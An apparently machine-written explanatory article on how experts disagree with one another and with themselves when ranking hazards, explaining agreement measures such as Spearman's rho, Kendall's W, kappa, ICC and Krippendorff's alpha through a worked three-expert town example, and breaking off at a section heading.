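# Expert disagreement and self-inconsistency in risk rankings, and when consensus is worth seeking

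## What is a subjective risk ranking, and in what ways can experts vary?

A subjective risk ranking orders hazards from most to least serious, based wholly or partly on people's judgement. Governments, hospitals, engineers and researchers make these rankings to decide which dangers deserve money and attention first. The judgements usually come from experts, and experts usually disagree. The same expert may also answer the same question differently some weeks later. Both kinds of variation affect how much anyone should trust the ranking.

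### Why judgement enters at all

Ranking hazards such as stroke and road accidents takes little judgement, because health statisticians count the deaths from each every year. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, point out that major accidents, by contrast, are too infrequent for past statistics to be a good guide, so safety analysts depend most on experts where the experts' answers are hardest to check. For some safety-critical systems, engineering standards set target failure rates so low that nobody could ever demonstrate that a system meets them.

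Data can also be scarce because the cases vary too much. *A Paired Comparison Experiment for Gathering Expert Judgment* (Mazzuchi, Linzey and Brunin, 2007) examined how often aircraft wiring fails. The failure rate depends on thirteen properties of the wire and its surroundings, such as gauge, vibration and contact with corrosive fluid, which combine into 995,328 possible environments. Failure records covered far too few of these, so the researchers consulted 14 wiring experts. In a newer field, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks from AI because many of those risks have barely been measured and the technology is changing quickly.

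Most official rankings mix judgement with data. The British government's National Risk Register now lists 95 risks. The department responsible for a risk assesses its likelihood and impact, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 edition. Panels from industry, charities, universities and local bodies then challenge the assessments, as the UK government explains in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). In 2026, the government raised the impact score for a failure of the drinking-water supply to the highest level because of new analysis.

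Rae and Alexander distinguish two meanings of "expert". An expert may be someone whose opinion gets extra weight because of their qualifications and experience, or someone whose forecasts are more accurate than other people's. A town assembling a panel can check qualifications and experience from a CV, but it can seldom check forecast accuracy for rare hazards.

### Three ways to obtain a ranking

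In direct ordering, an expert ranks a given list of hazards. Paul Slovic and colleagues used this method in an influential American study of 1985, which Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009) review in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*. Fifteen experts and three groups of lay people ordered 30 activities and technologies, including smoking, surgery and nuclear power, by the risk of dying that each posed across American society. Participants also gave the least risky item a value of 10 and rated the others against it. These ratings show how much riskier a participant considered one hazard than another, which ranks alone cannot show.

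A simpler version collects only each respondent's top choice. For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), 1,302 respondents each picked, from 33 global risks, the one most likely to cause a worldwide crisis that year. The Forum then ranked the risks by number of picks. This method is quick, but it ignores everything below first place, so a risk that every respondent considered the second most likely would score zero.

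In scoring, by contrast, the expert gives each hazard one or more numbers, and someone else derives the order. The British register scores impact and likelihood from 1 to 5. The likelihood scores stand for chances of less than 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and more than 25%, measured over five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious acts. With 95 risks in 25 cells, many tie. The likelihood bands also widen as they rise, so a hazard that scores 4 is between 5 and 125 times as likely as one that scores 2. Ranking hazards by the product of their two scores is therefore not the same as ranking them by probability times harm.

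The rule for turning scores into an order can matter as much as the scores. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to spread probability over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years 2025 to 2030. On average severity, competitive dynamics (the danger that a race between developers leads to unsafe systems) tied for first with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks, at 3.49 out of 5. On the chance of a catastrophe, the same judgements put it at 16.6%, behind both of those risks and the centralization of power. Saeri and colleagues also asked all their experts to name three top concerns, and overreliance on AI came eighth on that list but twentieth for severity. The experts had rated severity only for risks within their own expertise, so the gap reflects different respondents as well as a different question.

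The third form is pairwise comparison, in which the expert sees two hazards at a time and says which is worse. It suits qualities that people find hard to put a number on. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) gives this as the reason for using it and traces the theory to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. The drawback is the number of questions, since *n* hazards make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Five hazards need 10 comparisons, and the 15 wiring environments that Mazzuchi and colleagues chose for their workshop needed 105, which the experts went through twice, once for each type of wire failure.

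A statistical model then turns the choices into a scale. The wiring study used a version of the Bradley-Terry model, in which each environment *i* has a failure rate *h*ᵢ, and the probability that *i* fails before *j* is *h*ᵢ/(*h*ᵢ + *h*ⱼ). If one environment has three times the failure rate of another, the formula gives 3/(3 + 1), or a 75% chance that it fails first. The analyst estimates the rates that best fit how often the experts chose each environment. Multiplying every rate by ten would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so the comparisons yield only relative rates. To get absolute rates, Mazzuchi and colleagues proposed anchoring the scale to one environment with a good record of real failures.

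Pairwise comparison can also reveal contradictions in an expert's judgments, which a single ordered list cannot contain. An expert answering 105 separate questions can say that the first environment is worse than the second, the second worse than the third, and the third worse than the first. A few such circles are normal in a long questionnaire, but three of the 14 wiring experts produced so many, on both types of failure, that their answers were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, and the researchers dropped them.

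### Variability, reliability and accuracy

Inter-expert variability is the spread of judgements between experts on the same risks. Intra-expert variability is the difference between one expert's judgements of the same risks on different occasions, with no new information in between. An expert who moves flood up the list after reading a new flood map has learned something, so the change is not inconsistency.

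Experts who agree about a risk can still rank it differently because they interpret the terms differently. Rae and Alexander note that people read phrases such as "medium likelihood" in widely different ways, so two experts may tick the same box with different probabilities in mind, or different boxes with the same probability in mind. The word "risk" is also open to interpretation. In Slovic's study, the experts' ratings correlated at 0.92 with actual yearly deaths, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the lay groups. Wright and colleagues doubt that the comparison was fair, because the lay groups may have taken "risk" to include whether people run it voluntarily or can control it, and nobody had told them that the researchers would compare their answers with death rates. If a panel has not agreed on what "serious" means, its rankings will vary in ways that more evidence cannot fix.

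Reliability is how consistent judgements are across experts or occasions, and accuracy is how close they are to the truth. Wright and colleagues illustrate the difference with two faulty rulers. A metre rule that is really 99 centimetres long gives the same wrong answer every time, so it is reliable but inaccurate. An elastic rule gives a different answer each time, so it is unreliable and, in general, inaccurate too. Calling a ranking accurate assumes that a true order exists. Rae and Alexander accept this assumption for risk estimates that feed into safety decisions, but note that some scholars regard risk as largely a social construction and see little sense in comparing estimates with a true value.

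Inaccuracy has two parts, bias and noise. Bias is error in the same direction, shared by an expert's or a panel's judgements. Noise is the scatter of the judgements around their own average. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who co-wrote a book on noise, told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'* that the average of the squared errors equals bias squared plus noise squared. If *b* is the average error and *d* is the difference between one judgement's error and that average, then each error is *b* + *d*, and its square is *b*² + 2*bd* + *d*². The differences *d* add up to zero across the panel, so averaging the squares removes the middle term and leaves *b*² (bias squared) plus the average of *d*² (noise squared).

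Rae and Alexander compare estimating a risk to guessing the number of marbles in a jar. Suppose the jar holds 250 marbles and three people guess 220, 230 and 240. Their errors are −30, −20 and −10, and the average squared error is about 467. The bias, which is the average error, is −20. Squared, it accounts for 400 of the 467, and the scatter of the guesses accounts for the other 67. Averaging the guesses gives 230, which removes the scatter but leaves all of the bias.

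Suppose that nobody can open the jar. The three guesses still lie 10 apart, so anyone can measure the noise, but nobody can measure the bias. If the jar held 350 marbles, the guesses would look the same and the bias would be six times as large. Most risk panels are in this position because the true order of rare hazards stays unknown for decades or forever. As Kahneman points out, it is convenient that an organisation can measure its noise without knowing the right answers, but noise may be the smaller part of the error.

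Kahneman's definition also requires that noise be *unwanted* variability. He would not want all film reviewers to agree, for example. In a risk ranking, differences over facts are usually unwanted, because the experts are all assessing the same town, with one river and one power grid. Differences over how to weigh lost lives against lost income are as much about politics as about measurement.

A ranking doesn't show whether an expert exaggerates risks across the board. A complete ranking of five hazards uses each number from 1 to 5 once, so an expert who exaggerates every danger equally produces the same list as one who exaggerates none. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments*, found errors of roughly this kind among life-insurance underwriters and university students. Both groups overestimated how likely people were to die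 of various conditions, but put the conditions in quite good order. A council could have used either group's list to choose what to tackle first, but would have gone wrong using either group's estimates to decide how much to spend in total.

Bias about particular hazards distorts a ranking, and a whole group can share it. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, gave 106 pairs of causes of death to 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and asked which cause killed more Americans. Stroke killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose it. Participants found most pairs with so small a difference hard, but about half would have been right by guessing. Scores this far below half in two separate groups suggest a shared bias towards the wrong answer. Lichtenstein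 and colleagues called the judgements "highly consistent but systematically biased" and blamed, among other things, the ease with which vivid deaths come to mind. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks: Biased media, but unbiased minds*, has reopened the question of how people judge dramatic causes of death, but most participants in the 1978 study were wrong about stroke whichever explanation is right.

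Those participants were lay people, but training can also instil such errors. The 2009 review by Wright and colleagues describes how insurers train underwriters by grading juniors on how closely their judgements match those of their seniors. This produces agreement efficiently, but if the seniors are wrong about a condition, the juniors learn the mistake too, and they may not find out until a customer dies 20 years into a policy. By contrast, American weather forecasters get detailed feedback on their forecasts, and they have beaten the available statistical methods for some kinds of weather.

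Reliability is therefore necessary for an individual expert's accuracy, but doesn't guarantee it. Rae and Alexander call it a prerequisite for accuracy, which is true for individual experts because two different rankings of the same hazards, by the same definition of "serious", cannot both be correct. The average of a divided panel can still be close to the truth if the errors fall on both sides of it. Experts can also agree because they all make the same error, and statistical coefficients of agreement don't detect this. A set of metre rulers that were all 99 centimetres long would get a perfect coefficient.

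### Three experts and five hazards

In an invented example, a town asks three experts, A, B and C, to each rank five hazards alone, with 1 for the most serious. The hazards resemble those in the community risk registers of English local authorities and emergency services. According to the UK government, flooding, outages and pandemics consistently rank as high priorities in these registers. Later, with no new information about the town, each expert ranks the same hazards again.

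| Occasion | Expert | Flood | Fire | Epidemic | Cyberattack | Power failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| First | B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| First | C | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Second | A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Second | B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Second | C | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Inter-expert variability is the difference between experts' rows for the same occasion. For example, A and B both rank cyberattack and power failure as the town's lowest risks, while C ranks them highest. Intra-expert variability is the difference between one expert's two rows, and all three experts show some.

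The town's emergency planner, looking at this table, would want to know whether C dissented after filling in the form in a hurry or after thinking hard about how much of the town depends on one substation. The second occasion helps here, because a careless ranking should change when C repeats it. But a consistent ranking could still be a mistake, since someone who has misread the question may misread it the same way twice.

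The planner would also want to know whether persuading C to agree would make the panel's rankings more accurate, which the table doesn't show. A and B may have seen flood records that C has not, in which case an hour's conversation would correct C's mistake. But A and B may also have trained under the same teacher, at a time when a cyberattack on a town was hardly imaginable. The same conversation would then leave the planner with three matching lists and remove the only sign that something was wrong with them.

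## How is agreement between experts measured?

The town's emergency planner could start by looking at how far apart the experts' rankings are for each hazard. On the first occasion, A, B and C ranked fire 2, 1 and 3, and ranked cyberattack 4, 5 and 1. The standard deviation measures this spread. The planner squares each ranking's distance from the mean, adds the squares, divides by one less than the number of experts and takes the square root. The result is 1.0 for fire and 2.1 for cyberattack, the largest of the five hazards, so cyberattack is the one the experts most need to discuss.

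The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the answers. Suppose eight experts score a hazard from 0 to 10 and answer 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7. The middle half runs from 4 to 6, so the interquartile range is 2, and the standard deviation is 1.3. If the last expert had answered 10 instead of 7, the standard deviation would be 2.1 but the interquartile range would still be 2. This insensitivity to extreme answers is useful if the 10 was a mistake, but it is a drawback if the expert knew something the others did not.

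Neither measure shows whether the answers form one group or two. *Assessing the Measurement of Policy Positions in Expert Surveys* (Lindstädt, Proksch and Slapin, 2015) examined a 2010 survey in which 343 experts placed 237 European political parties on various scales. On economic policy, the French Front National and Poland's Civic Platform had similar average positions, a little right of centre. Experts on Poland agreed about Civic Platform, but experts on France used almost the whole scale for the Front National. Their answers had two peaks, so the average fell between two groups of experts.

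The standard error shrinks as a panel grows, but this doesn't mean the experts agree more. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of experts, so with enough experts it can become very small even when their answers cover the entire scale evenly, as Lindstädt and colleagues point out. A small standard error means only that another large group of similar experts would probably produce much the same average.

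A standard deviation also depends on the length of the scale, so a spread of 2 means one thing on a scale of 0–10 and another on a scale of 0–100. An index known as *r*wg corrects for this by comparing the observed variance *s*² (the square of the standard deviation) with the variance σ² of random answers:

*r*wg = 1 − *s*²/σ²

If all *A* possible answers are equally likely, σ² is (*A*² − 1)/12. A scale from 0 to 10 has 11 possible answers, so σ² is 10. The eight experts' ratings above have a variance of 1.71, which gives an *r*wg of 0.83. With the rating of 10 in place of the 7, *r*wg drops to 0.54.

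### Comparing two rankings

Spearman's rho measures how closely two complete rankings match. If *n* is the number of hazards and *d* is the difference between the two ranks that a hazard receives, then, as long as there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1))

Spearman's rho is 1 for identical lists, −1 for reversed lists, and 0 on average for unrelated lists. A and B differ by one place on four of the five hazards, so the sum of the squared differences, Σ*d*², is 4 and rho is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A and C differ by 3, 1, 2, 3 and 3 places, so Σ*d*² is 32 and rho is −0.6. B and C differ by 2, 2, 2, 4 and 2 places, which gives the same Σ*d*² and rho.

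Kendall's tau uses pairs of hazards instead of distances. With *P* pairs that both experts put in the same order and *Q* pairs that they put in opposite orders,

τ = (*P* − *Q*)/(*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

Five hazards make 10 pairs. A and B agree on 8 and disagree on 2, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. C agrees with each of them on 3 pairs and disagrees on 7, which gives −0.4. Tau is easier than rho to explain to a town council, because it can be restated as a probability. For a randomly chosen pair of hazards, A and B have an 80% chance of agreeing on which is worse. Rho squares the differences in rank, so it is more sensitive to a single hazard ranked very differently in the two lists. Rho and tau values are not interchangeable. For A and B, rho is 0.8 and tau is 0.6.

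### One number for the whole panel

Kendall's *W* extends the comparison to three or more complete rankings. It starts from the sum of the ranks that each hazard receives. If the experts agree, some hazards collect only low ranks and others only high ones, so the sums lie far apart. If they disagree, high and low ranks offset each other, an effect that *How should we aggregate ratings?* (2024) compares to destructive interference between waves. For *m* experts and *n* hazards,

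*W* = 12*S*/(*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

where *S* is the sum of the squared differences between the rank sums and their mean. In the town, the sums are 7 for flood, 6 for fire, 11 for epidemic, 10 for cyberattack and 11 for power failure. Their mean is 9, so *S* is 4 + 9 + 4 + 1 + 4 = 22, and *W* is 12 × 22/(9 × 120) = 0.24. Had B and C both copied A's list, the sums would have been 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, and *W* would have been 1.

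*W* is also a simple function of the average rho over all pairs of experts. Legendre (2005), in *Species Associations*, gives the relationship as

*W* = ((*m* − 1)ρ̄ + 1)/*m*

The town's three rhos average −0.13, and (2 × (−0.13) + 1)/3 is again 0.24. Unrelated rankings have an average rho of about 0, which gives a *W* of 1/*m*, or 0.33 for three experts. The town's panel therefore agrees slightly less than three random lists would on average. Chance-level agreement is commonly misread as a *W* of 0. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), for example, describes *W* as 0 when judges agree no more than chance would predict.

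A and B rank the risks similarly, with a rho of 0.8 and a *W* of 0.9 if the planner leaves C out. The planner can't tell this from the 0.24 alone, because two opposed camps can produce a low coefficient as easily as a panel of people guessing.

*W* requires rankings, so pairwise comparisons must first be converted into them. In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026), five evaluators each made 170 pairwise comparisons of texts. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each evaluator's choices and calculated *W* from the resulting rankings. These rankings were rough because each evaluator saw a given text only two or three times, and the researchers regard their values of *W* as underestimates of the true agreement.

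### The same order or the same scores

Experts who score risks can agree on their order and still disagree about every score. Lindstädt and colleagues imagine three raters who score the same three items 10, 8 and 6; 8, 6 and 4; and 4, 2 and 0. All three raters rank the items in the same order. But if the items were hazards and a council funded protection against every hazard scoring 6 or more, it would fund protection against three hazards on the first rater's scores, two on the second's and none on the third's.

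The kind of agreement that matters depends on how people will use the scores. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* notes that agreement on order is enough to pick out the highest and lowest items, but applying a fixed cut-off score requires absolute agreement. Terms vary between fields. Lindstädt and colleagues call agreement on order "reliability" and matching scores "agreement", while Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, prefers "consistency" and "consensus".

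Kappa measures how often two experts choose the same category, after a correction for chance. If *p*ₒ is the observed proportion of matches and *p*ₑ is the proportion expected by chance,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

In one of Stemler's examples, two judges each give 80 people a 0 or a 1 and agree on 77 of them, or 96%. But both judges give almost everyone a 0. Two judges who gave 0s at random that often would agree 94% of the time, so kappa is only (0.9625 − 0.9394)/(1 − 0.9394) = 0.38.

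Plain kappa counts a near miss as a complete failure, which makes little sense for a five-point severity scale. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements more weight:

κ*w* = 1 − Σ*w*ᵢⱼ*o*ᵢⱼ/Σ*w*ᵢⱼ*e*ᵢⱼ

Here *o*ᵢⱼ is the proportion of cases that the first expert puts in category *i* and the second in category *j*, *e*ᵢⱼ is the proportion expected by chance, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the penalty, usually the distance between the categories or the square of that distance. In another of Stemler's examples, two judges score 60 people from 0 to 4. They give the same score to 28 people (47%), and most of their disagreements are by a single point. Plain kappa for these scores is 0.32, while weighted kappa is 0.57 with distances as penalties and 0.76 with squared distances. An analyst who picks the weights after seeing the data can therefore choose which of these values to report.

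The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores from several experts. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the risks. Lindstädt and colleagues use this version:

ICC = (MSR − MSE)/(MSR + (*m* − 1)MSE + (*m*/*n*)(MSC − MSE))

The three mean squares come from a standard analysis of variance. MSR measures differences between the risks' average scores, MSC measures differences between the experts' average scores, and MSE measures the remaining variation. For the raters who gave 10-8-6, 8-6-4 and 4-2-0, MSR is 12, MSC is 28 and MSE is 0, so the absolute-agreement ICC is 12/(12 + 28) = 0.3. The consistency ICC omits the last term of the denominator, so differences in the experts' general level don't affect it. For these raters it is 12/12 = 1.

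*Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating both the consistency and the absolute-agreement intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), because a consistency ICC well above the absolute-agreement ICC shows that some raters score systematically higher than others. A planner who found this gap could still use the panel's ranking, but would need to adjust the scores before applying a cut-off.

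Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement *D*ₒ with the disagreement *D*ₑ expected by chance:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

For numerical scores, *D*ₒ is the average squared difference between two experts' scores for the same risk, and *D*ₑ is the average squared difference between any two scores in the data set. For the three raters, *D*ₒ is 18.7 and *D*ₑ is 20, so alpha is 0.07. A rater who is always severe lowers alpha so much because it pools all nine scores regardless of who gave them.

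Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, presents alpha as a measure of agreement for almost any kind of rating, and the software package *krippendorffsalpha* has separate distance functions for unordered categories, ordered categories and two kinds of numerical scale. Alpha can be calculated even when scores are missing, so it would suit a survey like that of Saeri and colleagues, in which experts rated only the risks in their own field.

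Hayes and Krippendorff, in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, proposed alpha as the standard measure because researchers were confused about which of the many coefficients to choose. Stemler objects to treating agreement as a single thing. The example of the three raters supports his view for risk rankings, because a council could not tell from an alpha of 0.07 that all three put the hazards in the same order.

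| Measure | What it needs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, interquartile range | Several answers about one risk | How far apart are the experts on this risk? |
| Spearman's rho | Two complete rankings | How far do the risks move between the two lists? |
| Kendall's tau | Two complete rankings | On how many pairs do the experts agree which risk is worse? |
| Kendall's *W* | Three or more complete rankings | How far does the panel share a single order? |
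| Weighted kappa | Two experts' ordered categories | How much closer are the experts than chance would make them? |
| ICC | Several experts' numerical scores | How much of the variation comes from the risks? |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Scores or categories, gaps allowed | How much smaller is the disagreement than chance would make it? |

### What a significant *W* leaves open

Researchers often report that their *W* is statistically significant. In the test that Legendre recommends, a computer randomly shuffles each expert's ranking, independently of the others, and recalculates *W*, repeating this thousands of times. The analyst then counts how often the shuffled rankings produced a *W* at least as high as the real one. If they rarely did, the experts' rankings are probably not all unrelated. That conclusion is weak, because it requires only that some experts agree with some others.

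Agreement can be statistically significant but very weak. In Legendre's data, the judges were 35 species of mite, and each species "ranked" 70 soil samples by how abundant it was in them. Kendall's *W* was only 0.069, which corresponds to an average Spearman's rho of 0.04, but none of 9,999 random shuffles of the data produced a *W* that high.

Legendre grouped the species by clustering, which puts judges (here, the species) with similar rankings together. One common method calculates rho for every pair of judges, joins the two most similar, and then keeps joining the most similar judges or groups. Several clustering methods gave the same two groups, of 24 and 11 species, with a *W* of about 0.3 within each.

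The division mattered for using the mites as indicators of soil conditions. Soil conditions explained 13% of the variation in the total when Legendre added up all 35 species, but 73% when the total included only the 20 species that agreed best within the larger group. An average over two camps of experts may be just as uninformative, although a risk panel seldom has anything like the soil measurements to reveal the problem.

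A panel can also be split into camps when *W* is not significant. Legendre simulated panels of 10 judges in which three small groups agreed internally but tended to oppose one another, and the overall test failed to detect any agreement. The planner should therefore check rho for every pair of experts, whatever the value of *W*.

In the town, clustering would group A and B at a rho of 0.8 and leave C alone. With only five hazards, this is weak evidence that A and B form a real camp. Of the 120 possible orders of five hazards, 8 have a rho of at least 0.8 with A's list, so a random list would match A's this well about 7% of the time. A panel of three also has three pairs in which such a match could occur by chance. Ranking more hazards would give better evidence, as would asking A and B for their reasons.

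### Near-identical scores and a low ICC

Because the ICC is a share of variation, it depends on how different the risks are as well as how closely the experts agree. Suppose one expert scores four hazards 1, 2, 4 and 5, and another scores them 1, 3, 3 and 5. They differ by one point on two hazards, and the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.91. Now suppose one expert scores the hazards 3, 3, 4 and 4, and the other scores them 3, 4, 3 and 4. They again differ by one point on two hazards, but the ICC is 0.

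In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), two AI models rated almost 8,000 messages from online discussions. They gave identical scores for respect for groups to 92.6% of the messages, but the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.294. For the quality of the justifications, they gave identical scores to fewer messages, 76.2%, but the ICC was higher, at 0.807. The ICC for respect was low because most messages had received the same score, which left little variation between messages.

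A low ICC can therefore mean that the experts disagree or that the risks are similar. Gwet (2021), in *Handbook of Inter-Rater Reliability*, warns that the ICC may not apply when the rated items are too similar, and devotes a chapter to an alternative, Finn's coefficient, from which *r*wg derives. For a panel that has shortlisted only serious hazards, *r*wg or the standard deviations would show whether the scores are close.

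In the second example, the experts' scores are nearly the same, but the low ICC still shows that the scores can't establish which of the four hazards is worst. A council could reasonably treat all four as about equally serious, and would be unwise to fund only the top-ranked one.

### Disagreement at the top of the list

Rho, tau and *W* give the bottom of a list as much weight as the top, but a council with money for two projects cares mainly about the first two places. Two experts could rank 20 hazards and agree exactly on places 5 to 20, but rank the top four in opposite orders, so that one expert's top two are the other's third and fourth. Rho would be 0.98, yet the experts would spend the money on different hazards.

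Top-*k* overlap measures this directly. It is the number of hazards that appear in the first *k* places of both lists, divided by *k*. In the 20-hazard example, the top-2 overlap is 0. In the town, A and B have a top-2 overlap of 1 because both put flood and fire in the first two places, and C has an overlap of 0 with each of them. Two random lists of *n* hazards overlap by *k*/*n* on average, which is 0.4 for the top two of five, so A and C's overlap of 0 could easily be due to chance.

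The overlap does not depend on order within the top *k*, and it can jump when a hazard slips by a single place. A sensible choice of *k* is therefore the number of hazards the council can afford to tackle, set before anyone sees the rankings, with neighbouring values checked as well. Sen, Salama and Quade (2011) note that researchers with the similar problem of picking a short list of important genes from a very large number use Spearman's footrule, which adds up the differences in rank without squaring them.

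### Labels and intervals

Reports often describe a coefficient with a word such as "substantial", but the cutoffs for these words vary. Stemler cites a widely used scale by Landis and Koch, on which a kappa of 0.41–0.60 is moderate and anything higher is substantial. *Empirical Investigation of Key Business Factors for Digital Game Performance* (2015) uses a scale on which anything below 0.44 is poor and "substantial" starts at 0.62, so a kappa of 0.42 would be poor rather than moderate.

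Labels for the ICC also vary. A value of 0.76 counts as "excellent" in *Systematic CT evaluation of reduction and hardware positioning*, a study of heel-bone surgery, but only as "good" in *Stable tendencies in spontaneous working memory usage during flexible behaviour*. Percentage thresholds for declaring consensus are also conventions.

Even if every study used the same scale, the same word could describe panels with quite different levels of agreement. Stemler notes that kappas from different studies are not comparable unless the categories are equally common in both. An ICC may refer to a single expert's scores or to the panel's average, and the ICC for the average is higher. If a single expert's ICC is 0.40, the ICC for the average of five such experts is 5 × 0.40/(1 + 4 × 0.40) = 0.77. On the scale in the heel-bone study, the first is "fair" and the second is "excellent", even though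 the experts agree equally well in both cases.

A confidence interval is more useful than a label, because it shows how much a result depends on who happened to be on the panel. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI, recommends using one to interpret the multi-rater version of kappa, which can be unstable when some categories are rare. The bootstrap is one way to get an interval. A computer draws a new panel of the same size from the real experts, with replacement, so some experts may appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the result, repeats this many times, and reports the range of the middle 95% of results.

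Lindstädt and colleagues used the bootstrap to check a measure of how far apart each country's parties stood on European integration. Belgium's figure was 40% higher than Spain's, but once they allowed for disagreement among the experts, they could not rule out that the two countries were equally divided.

The town's panel has three experts, which gives 27 equally likely draws, few enough to add up the ranks in every one and see which hazard comes first. Fire comes first in 13 draws, flood in 7 and cyberattack in 4, and fire and cyberattack tie in the other 3. On the real panel, fire's rank sum is 6 and flood's is 7, and a planner who saw only those sums might think the panel had settled on fire as its first choice.

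Bootstrapping *W* itself needs more care, because an expert drawn twice agrees perfectly with their own copy. None of the town's 27 draws gives a *W* below the observed 0.24, and most give a higher one, so an interval based on them would exaggerate the agreement. The distortion is smaller with a larger panel, because duplicates make up a smaller share of the pairs.

A narrow interval does not mean the panel is right. Lindstädt and colleagues stress that organisers choose experts for their knowledge, not at random from a population, and that one very knowledgeable expert may be worth more than several poorly informed ones.

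## How is one expert's inconsistency measured?

The most direct way to measure an expert's inconsistency is to ask them the same questions twice and compare the answers. Researchers call this a test-retest study. The town's planner already has the data for one, because A, B and C each ranked the five hazards twice.

Each expert swapped one pair of neighbouring hazards in the second ranking. A swapped fire and epidemic, while B and C swapped flood and epidemic. Each swap moved two hazards by one place, so Σ*d*² is 2, and Spearman's rho between an expert's two lists is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Nine of the ten pairs of hazards kept their order, so Kendall's tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Only 5 of the 120 possible orders match a given list at least this well, so a random ranking would match this well about 4% of the time.

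The three experts have the same coefficients, but some of their swaps would matter more than others to a council that can afford to tackle only two hazards. A's top two changed from flood and fire to flood and epidemic, and B's changed from fire and flood to fire and epidemic. C swapped only the bottom two, so C's advice to the council stayed the same.

These small changes also affect the agreement between experts. The rho between A and B was 0.8 on the first occasion and 0.5 on the second. A planner who asked only once would have seen one of these values without knowing that it could as easily have been the other.

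The planner can use the ICC for scores or kappa for categories, treating the two occasions as two raters. In an example from *Intrarater Reliability* (Gwet, 2008), a medical student examines 100 people twice for lung abnormalities and reaches the same conclusion about 89 of them. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.67.

### Hiding the repeats

Experts who recognise a question may repeat their earlier answer, which makes them look more consistent than they are. Grimstad and Jørgensen, in *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, reduced this risk by hiding a few repeats among many new questions. They asked seven experienced software professionals to estimate how many hours programming tasks would take, in three sessions about a month apart. Each session had 20 tasks, and six tasks appeared in two sessions, in a different position each time.

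Medical researchers often use similar designs, such as having doctors read the same mammograms or spine images twice. *A multicenter study to evaluate the analytical precision by pathologists* also rotated each microscope image between sessions. The town's planner can't disguise a list of only five hazards, but could mix them with 15 others and ask for scores, or repeat a few pairwise comparisons with the two hazards in reverse order.

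The interval between sessions also affects how much experts remember. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, report that doctors who saw the same medical images again after a few minutes to a few days recognised them slightly more often than chance. After 50 days, doctors had no conscious memory of the images. Haygood and colleagues also reviewed 68 radiology experiments in which memory might have affected the results, of which 46 left a gap between viewings. The median gap was 14 days, which may be too short. Even a long gap may not be enough for a striking case, because people who still remember a picture after a month may remember it a year later.

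The drawback of a longer interval is that experts have more time to learn something relevant. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study that compared intervals of one week, two weeks and a month, and found that people's agreement with themselves fell steadily as the interval grew. They may have been forgetting their first answers, in which case the longest interval gives the most accurate figure, or their opinions may have been changing, in which case it exaggerates the noise.

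An organiser with a limited budget must also choose between repeating a few cases many times and repeating many cases once. In Gwet's simulations, two to four ratings per case gave the most precise estimate for a fixed total number of ratings when the rater was fairly consistent. An organiser who can get 40 ratings from such an expert would therefore do better to have 20 hazards rated twice than five hazards rated eight times.

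### Noise or a change of mind

Since a justified change of mind is not inconsistency, the planner can ask whether the expert learned anything relevant between the two answers. But people may not know what changed their answer, so it also helps to look for patterns in the changes.

Noise should raise some answers and lower others, whereas learning often shifts them in one direction. Of the software professionals' 42 pairs of estimates, the second estimate was higher in 18, lower in 17 and the same in 7. If they had learned that such tasks usually take longer than expected, most estimates would have risen, so the differences look mainly like noise.

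In the town's rankings, by contrast, all three experts moved epidemic up by one place, which took it from joint last to second when the planner added up the ranks. If each expert had swapped a random pair of adjacent hazards, all three would have promoted the same hazard only about 3% of the time. The example assumes that they learned nothing new about the town, but a planner who saw this in practice would suspect a common cause, such as news of an outbreak abroad. The change would be justified if the news contained evidence about how easily the disease spreads, but not if it only made epidemics easier to imagine.

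A third round can also help distinguish a change of mind from random variation. An expert who has changed their mind should repeat their second answer, while one whose answers vary at random is just as likely to return to their first. This only identifies lasting changes, and does not show whether the expert had a good reason for them.

### What repeat studies have found

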